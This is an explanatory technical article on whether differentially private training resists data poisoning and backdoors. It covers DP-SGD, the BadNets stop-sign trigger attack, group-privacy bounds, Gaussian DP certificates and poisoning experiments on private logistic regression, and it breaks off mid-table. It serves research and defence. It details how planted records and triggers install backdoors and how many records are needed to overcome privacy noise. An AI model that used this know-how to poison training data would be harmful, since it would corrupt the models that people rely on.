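# Backdoor Poisoning and Gradient Manipulation Against Differentially Private Training

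## What differential privacy promises and what a backdoor attack does

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any one record in a dataset can change the probability of any result an algorithm computes from that dataset. A backdoor attack corrupts a machine-learning model during training so that it behaves normally on ordinary inputs but does what the attacker wants when an input carries a mark the attacker chose.

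Differential privacy and backdoor attacks both concern how much influence training data has on a model. If no single record can change a model much, perhaps an attacker who plants bad records cannot change it much either. Some researchers have proposed differentially private training as a defence on roughly this reasoning, but others argue that the reasoning is unsound.

### The guarantee

Statistics about large groups can reveal facts about individuals. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2013) illustrates this with two questions to a medical database: how many people in it have the sickle cell trait, and how many people not named X have it? Both answers cover a large group, but subtracting one from the other gives Mr X's status. Deleting names does not solve this either. Outsiders identified the medical records of a governor of Massachusetts by matching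 "anonymised" data with the public voter roll. DP counters such attacks by adding enough random noise to the answers that Mr X's presence or absence makes little difference to them.

Others may still learn something about Mr X despite this promise. Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, explains the limit with a smoker named Mary, whose insurance premiums rise after a study finds that smoking causes cancer. They would have risen even if Mary had stayed out of the study, because the finding rests on everybody else's data too. DP only covers harm from participation, so it does not cover the harm the finding did to Mary, and a study that could not reach the finding would be useless.

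The definition that Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, use for machine learning has two parameters, ε and δ, which together make up the privacy budget. Let M be an algorithm that makes some random choices, let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let S be any set of possible outputs. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every S,

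Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

If ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.72. Ignoring δ, this factor limits how much Mary's record can change the chance of any consequence of the output, such as an insurer consulting the database and then turning her down. If that has a 1% chance of happening without her record, it has at most a 2.72% chance with it. The inequality also holds with the two datasets swapped, so the chance with her record is at least about 0.37%. At ε = 0.1 the factor is only 1.11. At ε = 8 it is nearly 3,000, which puts the upper bound for the same 1% event above 100% and makes it useless.

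The δ term allows for rare failures. Abadi and colleagues want δ to be smaller than 1/n, where n is the number of records, because an algorithm that published each record in full with probability δ would still satisfy the definition. With δ = 1/n, that algorithm would expose one person on average.

The guarantee holds against an unusually strong adversary, whatever other information that adversary has. Abadi and colleagues also allow for one who knows the whole training procedure, reads the model's parameters and controls some or even all of the *other* training records, which they say could happen with crowdsourced data. DP researchers therefore expected malicious data from early on, but they set out to protect the privacy of one honest record from it. They made no claim about what the model would learn from the malicious records.

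Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have deployed DP. NIST, the US standards agency, describes it as relatively mature but lacking common standards. NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2025), by Near, Darais and colleagues, are meant to help organisations judge vendors' claims.

### What counts as one record

Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one record. In Abadi and colleagues' definition, one dataset contains an entry that the other lacks. *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?* (Oprea and Jagielski, 2021) lets neighbours differ in the contents of one row, which suits its attacker, who replaces rows. Replacing a row amounts to removing one and adding another, so the same ε gives a somewhat stronger guarantee under this second definition.

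The "one" refers to the unit of protection. It can be a single record such as a labelled photograph, a single sequence of text in a language model's training set, or everything contributed by one client, such as a phone or hospital. O'Reilly's *Eyes on the Privacy Unit*, a chapter for practitioners, points out that units in real deployments may not correspond to individuals, which obscures what the guarantee means. If the unit is one photograph, a person with 200 photographs in a dataset gets the full guarantee for each photograph but a much weaker one for the whole collection.

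The unit of privacy also matters for attacks. A malicious phone that contributes a thousand planted messages counts as one unit if the guarantee covers clients and as a thousand units if it covers messages. A reader can therefore infer very little about poisoning from a figure like "ε = 1" without knowing the unit.

### Differentially private training

Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent. For each training record, the trainer computes a gradient, which has one number per model parameter and gives the direction in which the model's error on that record rises fastest. Moving the parameters slightly in the opposite direction reduces the error. The trainer repeats this many thousands of times, using a small random batch of records each time.

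One could train a model in the normal way and add noise to the finished parameters. Abadi and colleagues rejected this because nobody has a useful bound on how much one record can affect the final parameters of a neural network, and noise sized for the worst case would ruin the model. They control each record's influence at every step instead. Their method, DP-SGD, is among the most widely used for private deep learning, according to *AdaDPIGU* (2025), a paper that proposes a variant of it. One step goes like this:

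1. The trainer draws a random batch. With N records in total and a target batch size of L, each record enters with probability L/N.
2. The trainer computes the gradient of each record in the batch separately and clips it. A gradient g longer than the clipping bound C shrinks to length C and keeps its direction, and a shorter one stays as it is. As a formula, g becomes g / max(1, ‖g‖/C).
3. The trainer adds up the clipped gradients.
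4. The trainer adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every entry of the sum, where σ is the noise multiplier.
5. The trainer divides the result by L and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction.

Clipping and noise depend on each other. Without clipping, a single unusual record could have an enormous gradient that no fixed amount of noise would hide. Clipping each record's gradient ensures that adding or removing a record changes the sum by at most C, so the trainer knows how much noise is enough. Many people also clip gradients in ordinary training to keep it stable, but there, clipping the batch average is usually enough. Clipping only the average would not give privacy, because one huge gradient could already have determined the average before it was clipped.

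Suppose σ = 4. A single record can shift the sum by at most C in any direction, while the noise in that direction has a standard deviation of 4C, so the noise mostly hides the record's effect. If 400 records in the batch have gradients of length C pointing the same way, they shift the sum by 400C, a hundred times the standard deviation of the noise. The noise does not grow with the number of records whose gradients align, which is why private training can learn at all.

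Each training step uses some of the privacy budget, and a method called the privacy accountant adds up the total. Abadi and colleagues give an example with batches of 1% of the data, σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps, so each record enters about a hundred batches. The best general theorem before their paper gives ε ≈ 9.34 for this run. Their accountant, which uses the exact shape of the noise, gives ε ≈ 1.26 for the same run. A reported ε is an upper bound on what leaks, so a better proof can lower it without any change to the model. This matters when comparing attacks "at the same ε".

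The main drawback of differentially private training is lower accuracy, because clipping distorts the average gradient and noise adds random error to it. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that results depend heavily on the clipping threshold, noise multiplier, learning rate, batch size and even the network's activation function.

### Federated learning, and who adds the noise

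In federated learning, clients train a shared model while keeping their data. A server sends the current model to the participating clients. Each one trains it a little on its own data and returns an update (the change to the parameters), and the server combines the updates into a new model. Oprea and Jagielski mention that Google trains word-prediction models this way with updates from Android phones.

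Keeping data on the phone does not by itself give differential privacy, because the updates and the finished model can still reveal something about the data. Developers therefore add clipping and noise here too, usually with the client as the unit of protection. *Improving Deep Learning with Differential Privacy using Gradient Encoding and Denoising* (2020) credits McMahan and colleagues with showing that user-level guarantees are feasible with an acceptable loss of accuracy. The clipping bound then applies to a client's whole update. Oprea and Jagielski consider this more aggressive than clipping per data point, since all the data on a phone shares one bound.

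Central and local DP differ in who adds the noise. In central DP, the clients trust the server to receive their updates and add noise once to the sum. In local DP, each client adds noise before sending anything, so the clients don't have to trust the server.

A survey technique from 1965 shows how local DP works. To answer an embarrassing yes-or-no question, a respondent tosses a coin. On heads they tell the truth, and on tails they toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A respondent whose true answer is yes says "yes" with probability 3/4, and one whose true answer is no says "yes" with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is ln 3, about 1.1. A single answer is only weak evidence about the respondent, but the researcher can estimate the share p of people with the trait because the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2.

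Local noise reduces accuracy more than central noise does, as OpenDP's *The Local Model*, a reference page from an open-source privacy project, also describes. If 10,000 clients each add independent noise with standard deviation σC, their sum carries noise with standard deviation 100σC (the square root of 10,000 is 100), whereas a trusted server would add noise with standard deviation σC once. Local DP also relies on clients to add the noise, and a malicious client can skip that step or send something else in its place.

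### Backdoors

Data poisoning means adding or changing training records to alter what a model learns. In *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) attribute the danger to developers now needing so much data that they automate and outsource its collection, with no trustworthy person checking what comes in. Some poisoning attacks are meant to reduce a model's accuracy on everything, which the developer will usually notice. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model still performs its intended task well.

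In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a backdoor into a classifier for US traffic signs. They copied training images of stop signs, pasted a trigger onto the copies, in this case a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, and changed the label from "stop" to "speed limit". After training on both the original and altered images, the classifier labelled 90.3% of the stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The classifier labelled the photographed sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

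Researchers measure such an attack with two numbers. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted, here 90.3%. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model gets right, here 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a classifier without the backdoor. Someone who tested the model on ordinary photographs would probably not find this drop of 0.7 percentage points suspicious.

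ASR needs a comparison, though, because a model can misclassify a triggered input for other reasons. In a second version of the attack, Gu and colleagues trained the classifier to give any sign with the yellow square a random wrong label, and its accuracy on those signs fell to 1.3%. But a classifier trained without the attack also did worse on signs with the square, at 82.0% instead of 90.0%. The comparison matters even more for private training, which makes models less accurate in general. Oprea and Jagielski remark that once a model misclassifies a point, it does not matter whether poisoning or privacy caused the error. Isolating the effect of the poison requires a comparison with a model that had the same private training on clean data.

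Gu and colleagues put a similar backdoor into a classifier of handwritten digits, using one or a few bright pixels in the corner of the image as the trigger. The network mislabelled over 99% of triggered digits, while its average error on clean ones did not rise. Some filters in its first layer responded specifically to the bright pixels, so the network had apparently learned the trigger as it would learn any other feature that predicts a label.

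These results are strong, but the setting favored the attacker. Gu and colleagues assumed that a dishonest company does all the training, and for some of the digit attacks they had to change the step size or batch size to make the training work. The smallest share of altered images they report as successful in the digit attacks is large, at 10% of the training set. None of the training was differentially private. The experiments show that an ordinary network can easily hold a backdoor, but they do not measure how many planted records an attacker would need against an honest trainer who clips gradients and adds noise.

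### Who the attacker is

NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning distinguishes an attacker's control over training data from control over the model, which includes sending malicious updates in federated learning.

An attacker who only supplies records might post images on a website that a developer collects from, or contribute to a crowdsourced dataset. The trainer is honest, so it computes the planted record's gradient, clips it and adds noise, as it does for every other record. The attacker can influence the gradient only by choosing the record, so they need records whose gradients still push the model toward the backdoor after clipping. Some attackers cannot choose the label, for example when antivirus software labels the files they submit. NIST notes that backdoor attacks without control over labels typically need more poisoned samples.

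An attacker who submits gradients or updates directly, usually as a client in federated learning, does not need any records. They can send any list of numbers, including one that no real data would produce, and can use the full length C every time they take part. If the server does the clipping, it can still enforce that length, but it has no simple way to tell whether an update came from honest training. Where the protocol leaves clipping or noise to the clients, the privacy proof assumes that they carry it out, so it does not cover clients that skip it.

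### Where privacy and integrity part

Differential privacy limits what the output of training reveals about any individual in the data. Integrity, in the security sense, means that the model does what its owner wants. A backdoored model can lack integrity even if its training was differentially private.

Suppose 800 of 8,000 traffic-sign images carry a yellow square and a false label. If any one of them is removed, the other 799 still support the rule "a yellow square means a speed limit", so the trained model will be almost the same, which is all that DP requires. A private algorithm is meant to learn patterns that many records support and that don't depend on any one record, while protecting individual details. It can therefore learn the yellow-square rule for the same reason it can learn from medical records that smoking causes cancer. The definition of DP does not distinguish a pattern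 that an attacker planted from one that occurs in the world.

The guarantee also gives some protection against poisoning, which is quite substantial when the attacker controls only one record. The definition covers every set of outputs, including the set of all models that label a particular stop sign with a yellow square as a speed limit. If clean training produces such a model with probability 1%, then at ε = 1 an attacker who adds a single record can raise this to at most 2.72% plus δ, however they design the record. NIST lists DP among the proposed defences against targeted poisoning, where the attacker wants to change the prediction on a few chosen inputs. It says the protection follows directly from the definition, but that private models may be less accurate.

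The bound weakens as the attacker adds more records, and a backdoor normally takes many. Researchers call the weaker guarantee for several records group privacy. Oprea and Jagielski argue that DP itself is not a defence against poisoning. Where private training has resisted attacks, they attribute much of this resistance to gradient clipping, which a developer could use without any noise or privacy guarantee. An attack may still fail when the bound is weak, because DP-SGD clips each of the 800 planted gradients to length C and adds noise to the sum, but only experiments can show how much this hinders the attack.

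## How the guarantee weakens as poisoned records are added

Under differential privacy, one record can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus δ. If an attacker plants k records, the factors multiply to e^(kε). The exact bound, called group privacy, follows from the definition in a few lines.

### From one record to k

Start with the clean dataset D₀ and add the planted records one at a time, which gives D₁, D₂ and so on up to Dₖ. Each dataset is a neighbour of the one before it. Let pᵢ be the probability that training on Dᵢ produces a model the attacker would be happy with. The definition of DP then applies to every step in the chain:

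pᵢ ≤ e^ε · pᵢ₋₁ + δ.

Two steps give p₂ ≤ e^ε · (e^ε · p₀ + δ) + δ, which is e^(2ε) · p₀ + (1 + e^ε) · δ. After k steps, p₀ has picked up the factor e^(kε), and δ has picked up the sum 1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε). That sum is a geometric series, and writing it in closed form gives the version that Oprea and Jagielski use:

pₖ ≤ e^(kε) · p₀ + (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1) · δ.

The δ term grows quickly because each step multiplies the δ accumulated in earlier steps. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, it is about 0.09% for five records, 13% for ten and more than 100% for thirteen. At thirteen records, the inequality therefore allows poisoned training to always produce an outcome that clean training would never produce.

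The attacker's k counts units of protection, so if the stated ε covers adding or removing a record, 20 replaced records count as 40.

For a backdoor, suppose a model trained privately on clean data gives the attacker's chosen label on 1% of triggered inputs, averaged over many training runs. Under pure DP (δ = 0), poisoning k records can raise this average attack success rate (ASR) to at most 1% · e^(kε). With ε = 1, the cap is 2.7% for one record, 7.4% for two, 20% for three and 55% for four. At five records it is 148%, so it no longer limits the attack. With ε = 0.1, it takes 47 records for the cap to pass 100%. In general, it takes about 4.6/ε records, since 4.6 is approximately the natural logarithm of 100.

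For a model trained with ε = 1, the inequality no longer rules out a backdoor installed with five poisoned records, but this does not show that five records can install one.

The same definition also limits how fast the attack's probability of failing can shrink, which gives a little more protection. With ε = 1, applying the tighter of the two limits at each step caps the attack's success probability at 83% for five poisoned records and 94% for six. With ε = 0.1, the cap is 77% at 47 records. Pure DP therefore never lets an attacker reach certainty, but a guarantee that the attack will fail at least 6% of the time is of little use to a defender.

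### The case for privacy as a defence

In *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) used group privacy to argue for DP as a general defence. They assumed a strong attacker who knows the whole training set and the learning algorithm, including the noise distribution, but not the noise values the trainer will actually draw. The attacker may change, add or delete up to k records.

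The attacker tries to minimise a cost, which measures how far the trained model is from what the attacker wants. The cost could be the distance between the model's parameters and those the attacker prefers, or the model's error on some inputs that carry the attacker's labels. An attacker who just wants the model to do badly can use the negative of its error on correctly labelled inputs. Training is random, so the attacker minimises the average cost, J.

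For any cost that cannot be negative, Ma and colleagues prove that

J(poisoned) ≥ e^(−kε) · J(clean)

for every ε-differentially private learner. The proof uses the fact that the average of a non-negative quantity is the area under a curve, namely the probability that the quantity exceeds a, plotted against a. DP limits how far each of those probabilities can fall when one record changes, so the area cannot fall further than that either. Repeating the argument k times gives the result. For a cost that is never positive, such as minus the model's error, the average error can grow by a factor of at most e^(kε).

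An attacker who wants to divide the cost by τ therefore needs at least (ln τ)/ε records, rounded up. In the backdoor example, let the cost be the share of triggered inputs on which the attack fails, which is 99% for the clean model. Reducing it to 1% (τ = 99) takes at least five records with ε = 1 and at least 46 with ε = 0.1.

With δ above zero, the proof also needs a largest possible cost, B. The bound becomes

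J(poisoned) ≥ e^(−kε) · (J(clean) + s) − s, where s = Bδ/(e^ε − 1),

or zero if that is larger. Under pure DP no number of poisoned records can bring a positive cost down to exactly zero. Ma and colleagues point out that (ε, δ)-DP does not exclude this, since the minimum number of records for a cost of zero is now finite. In the example with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, it is 13.

This is a better guarantee than most defences against poisoning offer. It holds against the worst possible attacker, so the defender doesn't have to predict the attack, and it covers every differentially private learner. Only the training has to be random, whereas an earlier use of DP against test-time attacks required the classifier to make random predictions.

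### Attacks on private learners

Ma and colleagues then attacked the learners they had just defended, using what they believed were the first poisoning attacks designed against private training. They targeted logistic regression, which predicts one of two classes, and ridge regression, which predicts a number. For privacy, each model used either objective perturbation, which adds a random term to the function that training minimises, or output perturbation, which adds noise to the finished parameters.

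The attack repeatedly calculates how a small change to a training record would change the average cost, then adjusts the record in the direction that lowers it. It keeps the altered records within the range the learner expects so that they do not stand out. Ma and colleagues compared attacks that simulate the privacy noise with attacks that ignore it, and tried two ways of choosing which records to alter. The attack that was generally most effective simulated the noise and chose its records by calculating changes to the whole dataset, then selecting the k records with the largest changes.

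One experiment used 317 artificial points in two dimensions, with objective perturbation and ε = 0.1. The table gives the average cost for three attack goals. A lower cost is better for the attacker.

| Attacker's goal | 10 records altered | All 317 altered |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the error on chosen points | −0.60 | −1.79 |
| Make the model predict chosen labels | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Move the parameters to a chosen value | 3.43 | 1.20 |

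Ma and colleagues judged that ten poisoned records were not enough to reduce the cost significantly. The attacks became steadily more effective as the number of records rose from 20 to 100, which agrees in direction with the theory. At ten records, the theorem still implies that no attack could have reduced a non-negative cost by more than 63%, since e^(−1) is 0.37.

They also attacked models trained on real data. In one dataset, of 310 orthopaedic patients, the attacker wanted a logistic regression with ε = 0.1 to classify ten similar patients with abnormal vertebrae as normal. Under both kinds of noise, the attack brought the average cost below 0.69, the value for a model that is undecided between the two classes. In the other dataset, of 1,598 red wines, the attacker wanted a ridge regression with ε = 1 to give a very poor wine a high score. Altering 100 records (6.3% of the data) reduced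 the cost considerably. In this experiment, e^(−100) is so small that the theorem offers no practical protection.

In a further test, they kept 100 poisoned records and weakened the privacy from ε = 0.1 to ε = 0.5. The attack improved, and its cost came closer to the theoretical minimum. But for non-negative costs, that minimum is practically zero throughout this range, since e^(−kε) is already about 1/22,000 at ε = 0.1. The result supports the view that more noise makes poisoning harder, but it gives little evidence of how accurate the bound is when few records are poisoned, which is where the bound matters.

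All the attacks did less damage than the theorem allows. Ma and colleagues suggest that this is either because the bound relies only on the learner being private and ignores how it learns, or because their attacks were not good enough. If the bound is loose, private learners are safer than the theory promises, but if the attacks were weak, a more skilled attacker will do more damage. The experiments can't separate the two explanations. They also didn't include backdoors, since the attacks were designed to change predictions on ordinary inputs, and in the classification tasks they altered only the features, not the labels.

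Oprea and Jagielski object that the theorem compares a private model trained on poisoned data with a private model trained on clean data, so a developer cannot use it to judge whether a private model would resist poisoning better than an ordinary one. They think the comparison is more useful when something such as regulation already requires DP and the developer wants to know how robust the model will be.

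The objection matters because the cap starts from the private model's own error rate. If privacy noise makes the clean model give the attacker's label on 5% of triggered inputs instead of 1%, the cap at ε = 0.1 passes 100% at 30 poisoned records instead of 47. Adding noise lowers ε but may raise the error rate that e^(kε) multiplies. Still, ordinary training has no such cap, and the guarantee of Ma and colleagues is meaningful for very small numbers of poisoned records.

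### A tighter cap for Gaussian noise

The chain of inequalities treats every private algorithm alike. DP-SGD adds Gaussian noise, and for Gaussian noise there is a more exact calculation.

Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, describe privacy as a guessing game. An observer sees the output and has to decide whether the algorithm ran on dataset D or on its neighbour D′. The observer can make two kinds of error: a false alarm, which is to answer D′ when the truth is D, and a miss, which is to answer D when the truth is D′. An algorithm satisfies μ-Gaussian DP if the game is at least as hard as looking at a single number and deciding whether it came from a bell curve centred on 0 or one centred on μ, both with standard deviation 1. If the observer accepts a false-alarm rate of α, the lowest possible miss rate in the bell-curve game is

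Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

To turn this into a limit on poisoning, let D be the clean data and D′ the poisoned data, and let the observer answer "poisoned" whenever the model does what the attacker wants. The false-alarm rate is then p₀, the probability of that behaviour after clean training. The probability after poisoning is one minus the miss rate, so with one planted record it is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₀) + μ). Dong and colleagues prove that a μ-Gaussian guarantee for one record becomes a kμ-Gaussian guarantee for k records. The cap is therefore

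pₖ ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₀) + kμ).

Each record can move the bell curve by at most μ. The same formula holds for an average ASR, because in the theory the observer can answer "poisoned" with any probability between 0 and 1.

They also give an exact conversion between μ and the usual privacy budget:

δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this gives μ ≈ 0.268. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, the cap reaches 50% when kμ = 2.33, which takes about nine records. The next table compares this with the simple formula for pure DP, again starting from 1%.

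| Planted records | Pure DP, ε = 1 | Pure DP, ε = 0.1 | Gaussian DP, μ ≈ 0.27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 20% | 1.3% | 6.4% |
| 5 | over 100% | 1.6% | 16% |
| 9 | over 100% | 2.5% | 53% |
| 20 | over 100% | 7.4% | 99.9% |
| 47 | over 100% | over 100% | nearly 100% |

At five records, the Gaussian calculation still limits the ASR to 16%, but the chain of inequalities for ε = 1 no longer gives a useful bound. This is because a pair like (1, 10⁻⁵) describes Gaussian noise incompletely. The same noise also satisfies (0.5, 0.004)-DP and infinitely many other pairs, which a chain built on one pair ignores. Dong and colleagues show that even if an algorithm is purely ε-private for single records, its exact guarantee for large groups approaches a shape that no pair (ε, δ) can describe.

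The improvement delays the loss of protection by only a few records, though. Dong and colleagues call μ = 3 "basically non-private", because an observer can keep both kinds of error down to 7%. Eleven records with μ = 0.268 each add up to about 3, and 23 add up to more than 6, where they consider that the guarantee provides almost no protection.

A reported budget of ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ is not enough for a developer to use the last column, because an algorithm can satisfy that budget without satisfying 0.268-Gaussian DP. The conversion is exact for an algorithm that adds Gaussian noise once to a quantity with limited sensitivity. For DP-SGD, which adds noise at every step to gradients from a random batch, it is an approximation that improves over many steps.

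### Certifying individual predictions

The inequality can also help the defender. Suppose that a two-class classifier, trained many times on the same data with fresh noise, labels a certain input "stop" in 99% of the runs. By the Gaussian formula, changing k records cannot reduce this share below Φ(2.33 − kμ). At μ = 0.268, this bound stays above 50% for up to eight records. A developer who trains many models and takes the majority vote can therefore certify that changing up to eight records would not have changed this prediction, though this requires much more training than a single model does.

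In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) trace several such certificates to Ma and colleagues. Xie and colleagues (2023) studied a similar property for clients in federated learning, and Liu and colleagues (2023) certified individual predictions by improving the group-privacy analysis of DP-SGD's noise.

A backdoor attacker changes the test input as well as the training data. The caps above start from the clean model's behaviour on *triggered* inputs, so they limit only what the planted records add. The trigger may do some harm by itself, for instance by covering part of a sign. A certificate that the triggered sign gets the same label as the untouched one therefore has to cover both changes.

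*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) does this by also adding noise to the test input and combining the two guarantees. The method keeps the smallest δ for every ε instead of a single (ε, δ) pair, which avoids the loss described above. It also treats added and deleted records separately, because a proof that covers exactly three additions and two deletions can be stronger than one that covers any five changes. On two standard image datasets, its certificates for DP-SGD are stronger than those of Liu and colleagues. These certificates only cover triggers that change the input by less than a stated distance.

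### The same growth inside DP-SGD

To see why protection weakens, suppose an attacker plants k records whose gradients all point in the same direction and are at least as long as the clipping bound C. Each record enters a given batch with probability q, and training lasts T steps.

In an average step, qk of the planted records are in the batch, and together they push the sum of gradients by qkC. Over the whole run the push adds up to TqkC. The noise in that same direction has a standard deviation of σC at each step. Noise from different steps is independent and partly cancels, so its total standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of steps, to √T · σC. Dividing the push by the noise gives

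TqkC / (√T · σC) = qk√T / σ.

The clipping bound C cancels out. A smaller C reduces the attacker's push, but the trainer scales the noise to C, so the ratio of push to noise stays the same. The batch size and step size also cancel once q is fixed.

With q = 0.01, T = 1,000 and σ = 1.2, one record enters about ten batches and pushes the model by a total of 10C, while the total noise has a standard deviation of about 38C. The ratio is 0.26, so the noise hides the record well. Twenty records push by 200C against the same noise, a ratio of 5.3. They would not be detectable in any single step, where their average push is 0.2C and the noise is 1.2C, but their pushes all point the same way and add up over the 1,000 steps.

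The ratio for one record is a rough version of μ. *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) gives the formal value for DP-SGD as approximately

μ = q · √(T · (e^(1/σ²) − 1)),

which is 0.32 in this example and corresponds to ε of about 1.2 at δ = 10⁻⁵. It is higher than 0.26 because the privacy analysis assumes an observer who sees every step, and such an observer can learn something from the unusually large jumps that occur when the record is in the batch. A total over the whole run misses this. With more noise per step, the two figures converge.

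Records whose gradients all have the maximum length and point in the same direction are also the worst case when the group guarantee is computed exactly. Ganesh (2024) computed the guarantee for groups of k records directly in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling via Mixture of Gaussians*. To show that the result cannot be improved without further assumptions, he constructed a one-parameter training problem in which the k records always have such gradients and all other gradients are zero.

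Before this, the standard method was to apply a general formula that turns an (ε, δ) guarantee for one record into (kε, k·e^(kε)·δ) for k records. A reasonable δ for the group then requires an extremely small δ for the single record, and the software can fail at such small values. In one of Ganesh's examples, with 2,000 steps, q = 0.01 and σ = 1, a widely available privacy library returned ε = ∞ for groups of nine or more. His method gave a finite value close to nine times the ε for one record. In his experiments, the group's ε grew almost in proportion to k, even where it had reached about 50, but it grew exponentially under the general formula.

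This is useful for protecting a person with nine photographs in a dataset, but less useful against poisoning. The cap of 1% · e^(kε) is already based on an ε that grows in proportion to k, and an ε of 50 restricts an attacker no more than an infinite one does. Ganesh's result suggests that the loss of protection is real for the worst kind of data, and that better accounting will not remove it.

How the trainer forms batches may matter. Each of Ganesh's batches is a fresh random sample. *Generalizing DP-SGD with Shuffling and Batch Clipping* (2022) analyses training that shuffles the data and works through it in order, and finds that the loss of privacy grows with √k instead of k. If that rate applied to the example with μ = 0.268, the cap would reach 50% at about 75 records instead of nine. This would be a worthwhile gain, but 75 records is still a small fraction of a dataset of 50,000.

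A ratio of 5.3 means that someone who knew where to look could almost certainly detect that the twenty planted records had been in the training data. To install a working backdoor, the shift must also make the model give the attacker's label when the trigger is present, despite the noise in every other direction. In a model with a million parameters, the total length of the noise is about a thousand times its standard deviation in any one direction, so a shift of 5.3 standard deviations is only about 0.5% as long as the noise. Whether the rest of the noise spoils the backdoor depends on the model, and one has to train it to find out.

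Real records also don't push at full length for a whole run. In the logistic regression that Ma and colleagues attacked, a record with features x and label y (+1 or −1) pulls on the parameters θ with a force of

y · x / (1 + e^m), where m = y · θᵀx.

The margin m is high when the model confidently predicts the record's given label. When the model gives both labels equal probability, m is 0 and the record's gradient is half as long as x. The gradient falls to 12% of the length of x at m = 2 and to 0.7% at m = 5. A planted record therefore pulls the model strongly while the model still predicts the other label, and very little once the model has learned the false one. The trainer adds the same amount of noise throughout, but the record's gradient may by then be much shorter than C, so TqkC overstates the total push.

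The poisoned records' pull fades because the backdoor is taking hold, so the fading does not necessarily protect the defender. If noise later weakens the backdoor, the margin falls and the pull returns. An attacker who submits updates directly does not face this limit.

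## A private logistic regression attacked with five mislabelled copies

DP-SGD clips gradients as well as adding noise, and clipping might resist poisoning by itself, so it is hard to tell from DP-SGD how much protection a privacy guarantee gives. In a short 2021 workshop paper, Oprea and Jagielski therefore attacked a private learner that does not clip. Their attacker tries to make the trained model misclassify one chosen test point, such as an image of a handwritten 3, by replacing five training records with copies of it labelled 5.

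This attack is targeted poisoning without a trigger, so it is simpler than a backdoor. The group-privacy bound applies to both in the same way, since it covers every outcome of training. A trigger can cause mistakes by itself, but here the test image never changes, so any change in the model's prediction must come from the planted records or the privacy noise.

### Objective perturbation

The learner is a logistic regression with objective perturbation, a method that Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate (2009), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, set out in full. Ordinary logistic regression looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss plus a regulariser, which is a penalty on large parameters. The private version adds a random term and minimises

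average loss + Λ · N(θ) + bᵀθ / n,

where N is the regulariser, Λ is its weight and n is the number of records. The trainer draws the vector b once, before training, with a density proportional to e^(−β‖b‖), where β is at most ε/2. The new term tilts the function in a random direction, which moves its minimum.

This is private because replacing one record has a limited effect on the probability density of any finished model. At the minimum the gradient is zero, so b must exactly cancel the combined gradient of the records and the regulariser. For any dataset and any finished model, exactly one b could therefore have produced that model. If every record has length at most 1, its gradient in logistic regression also has length at most 1, and replacing it changes the required b by a length of at most 2. The density of b then changes by a factor of at most e^(2β). Replacing a record also slightly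 stretches or squeezes the mapping from b to models, and Chaudhuri and colleagues set β a little below ε/2 to allow for this. The total factor is at most e^ε, with δ = 0.

Oprea and Jagielski value this method mainly because it becomes ordinary logistic regression as ε grows and the noise disappears. They rescaled every record to length 1 for both the private and ordinary models, so a single record can influence both equally. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of privacy.

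The formula implies that the noise b has a standard deviation of at least 2√(d + 1)/ε along any one direction, where d is the number of features. With ε = 1, this is about 3.5 for two features and about 56 for the 784 pixels of a small image. Five replaced records can change the total pull by at most 10, so one might expect the noise to overwhelm the attack on images.

### Vulnerability and friendly fire

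Oprea and Jagielski used the artificial points from Ma and colleagues, moved onto a circle, and the threes and fives from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They attacked one target at a time and trained each kind of model repeatedly to average out the noise. The main text gives 100 targets, but the appendix gives 20.

They measured the loss on the target, which is close to zero if the model confidently predicts the true label. Let L₀ and L₁ be the average loss of the ordinary model after clean and poisoned training, and P₀ and P₁ the same for the private model. Their vulnerability score is

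V = (P₁ − L₀) / (L₁ − L₀).

A score of 0 means that the private model, trained on the poisoned data, does as well on the target as an ordinary model trained on clean data. A score of 1 means that it does no better than an ordinary model trained on the poisoned data.

A defence can also do damage when nobody is attacking. Oprea and Jagielski call this friendly fire and measure it as the probability that the defence raises the loss on a point by more than a threshold T. In this experiment, T was 0.1 and the training data were clean.

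| Data | ε | Private accuracy | Median V | Middle half of V | Median friendly fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 0.5 | 92.0% | 4.32 | 3.81 to 5.30 | 31% |
| Artificial | 1 | 95.7% | 2.00 | 1.74 to 2.34 | 11% |
| Artificial | 2 | 97.5% | 1.16 | 1.06 to 1.27 | 3% |
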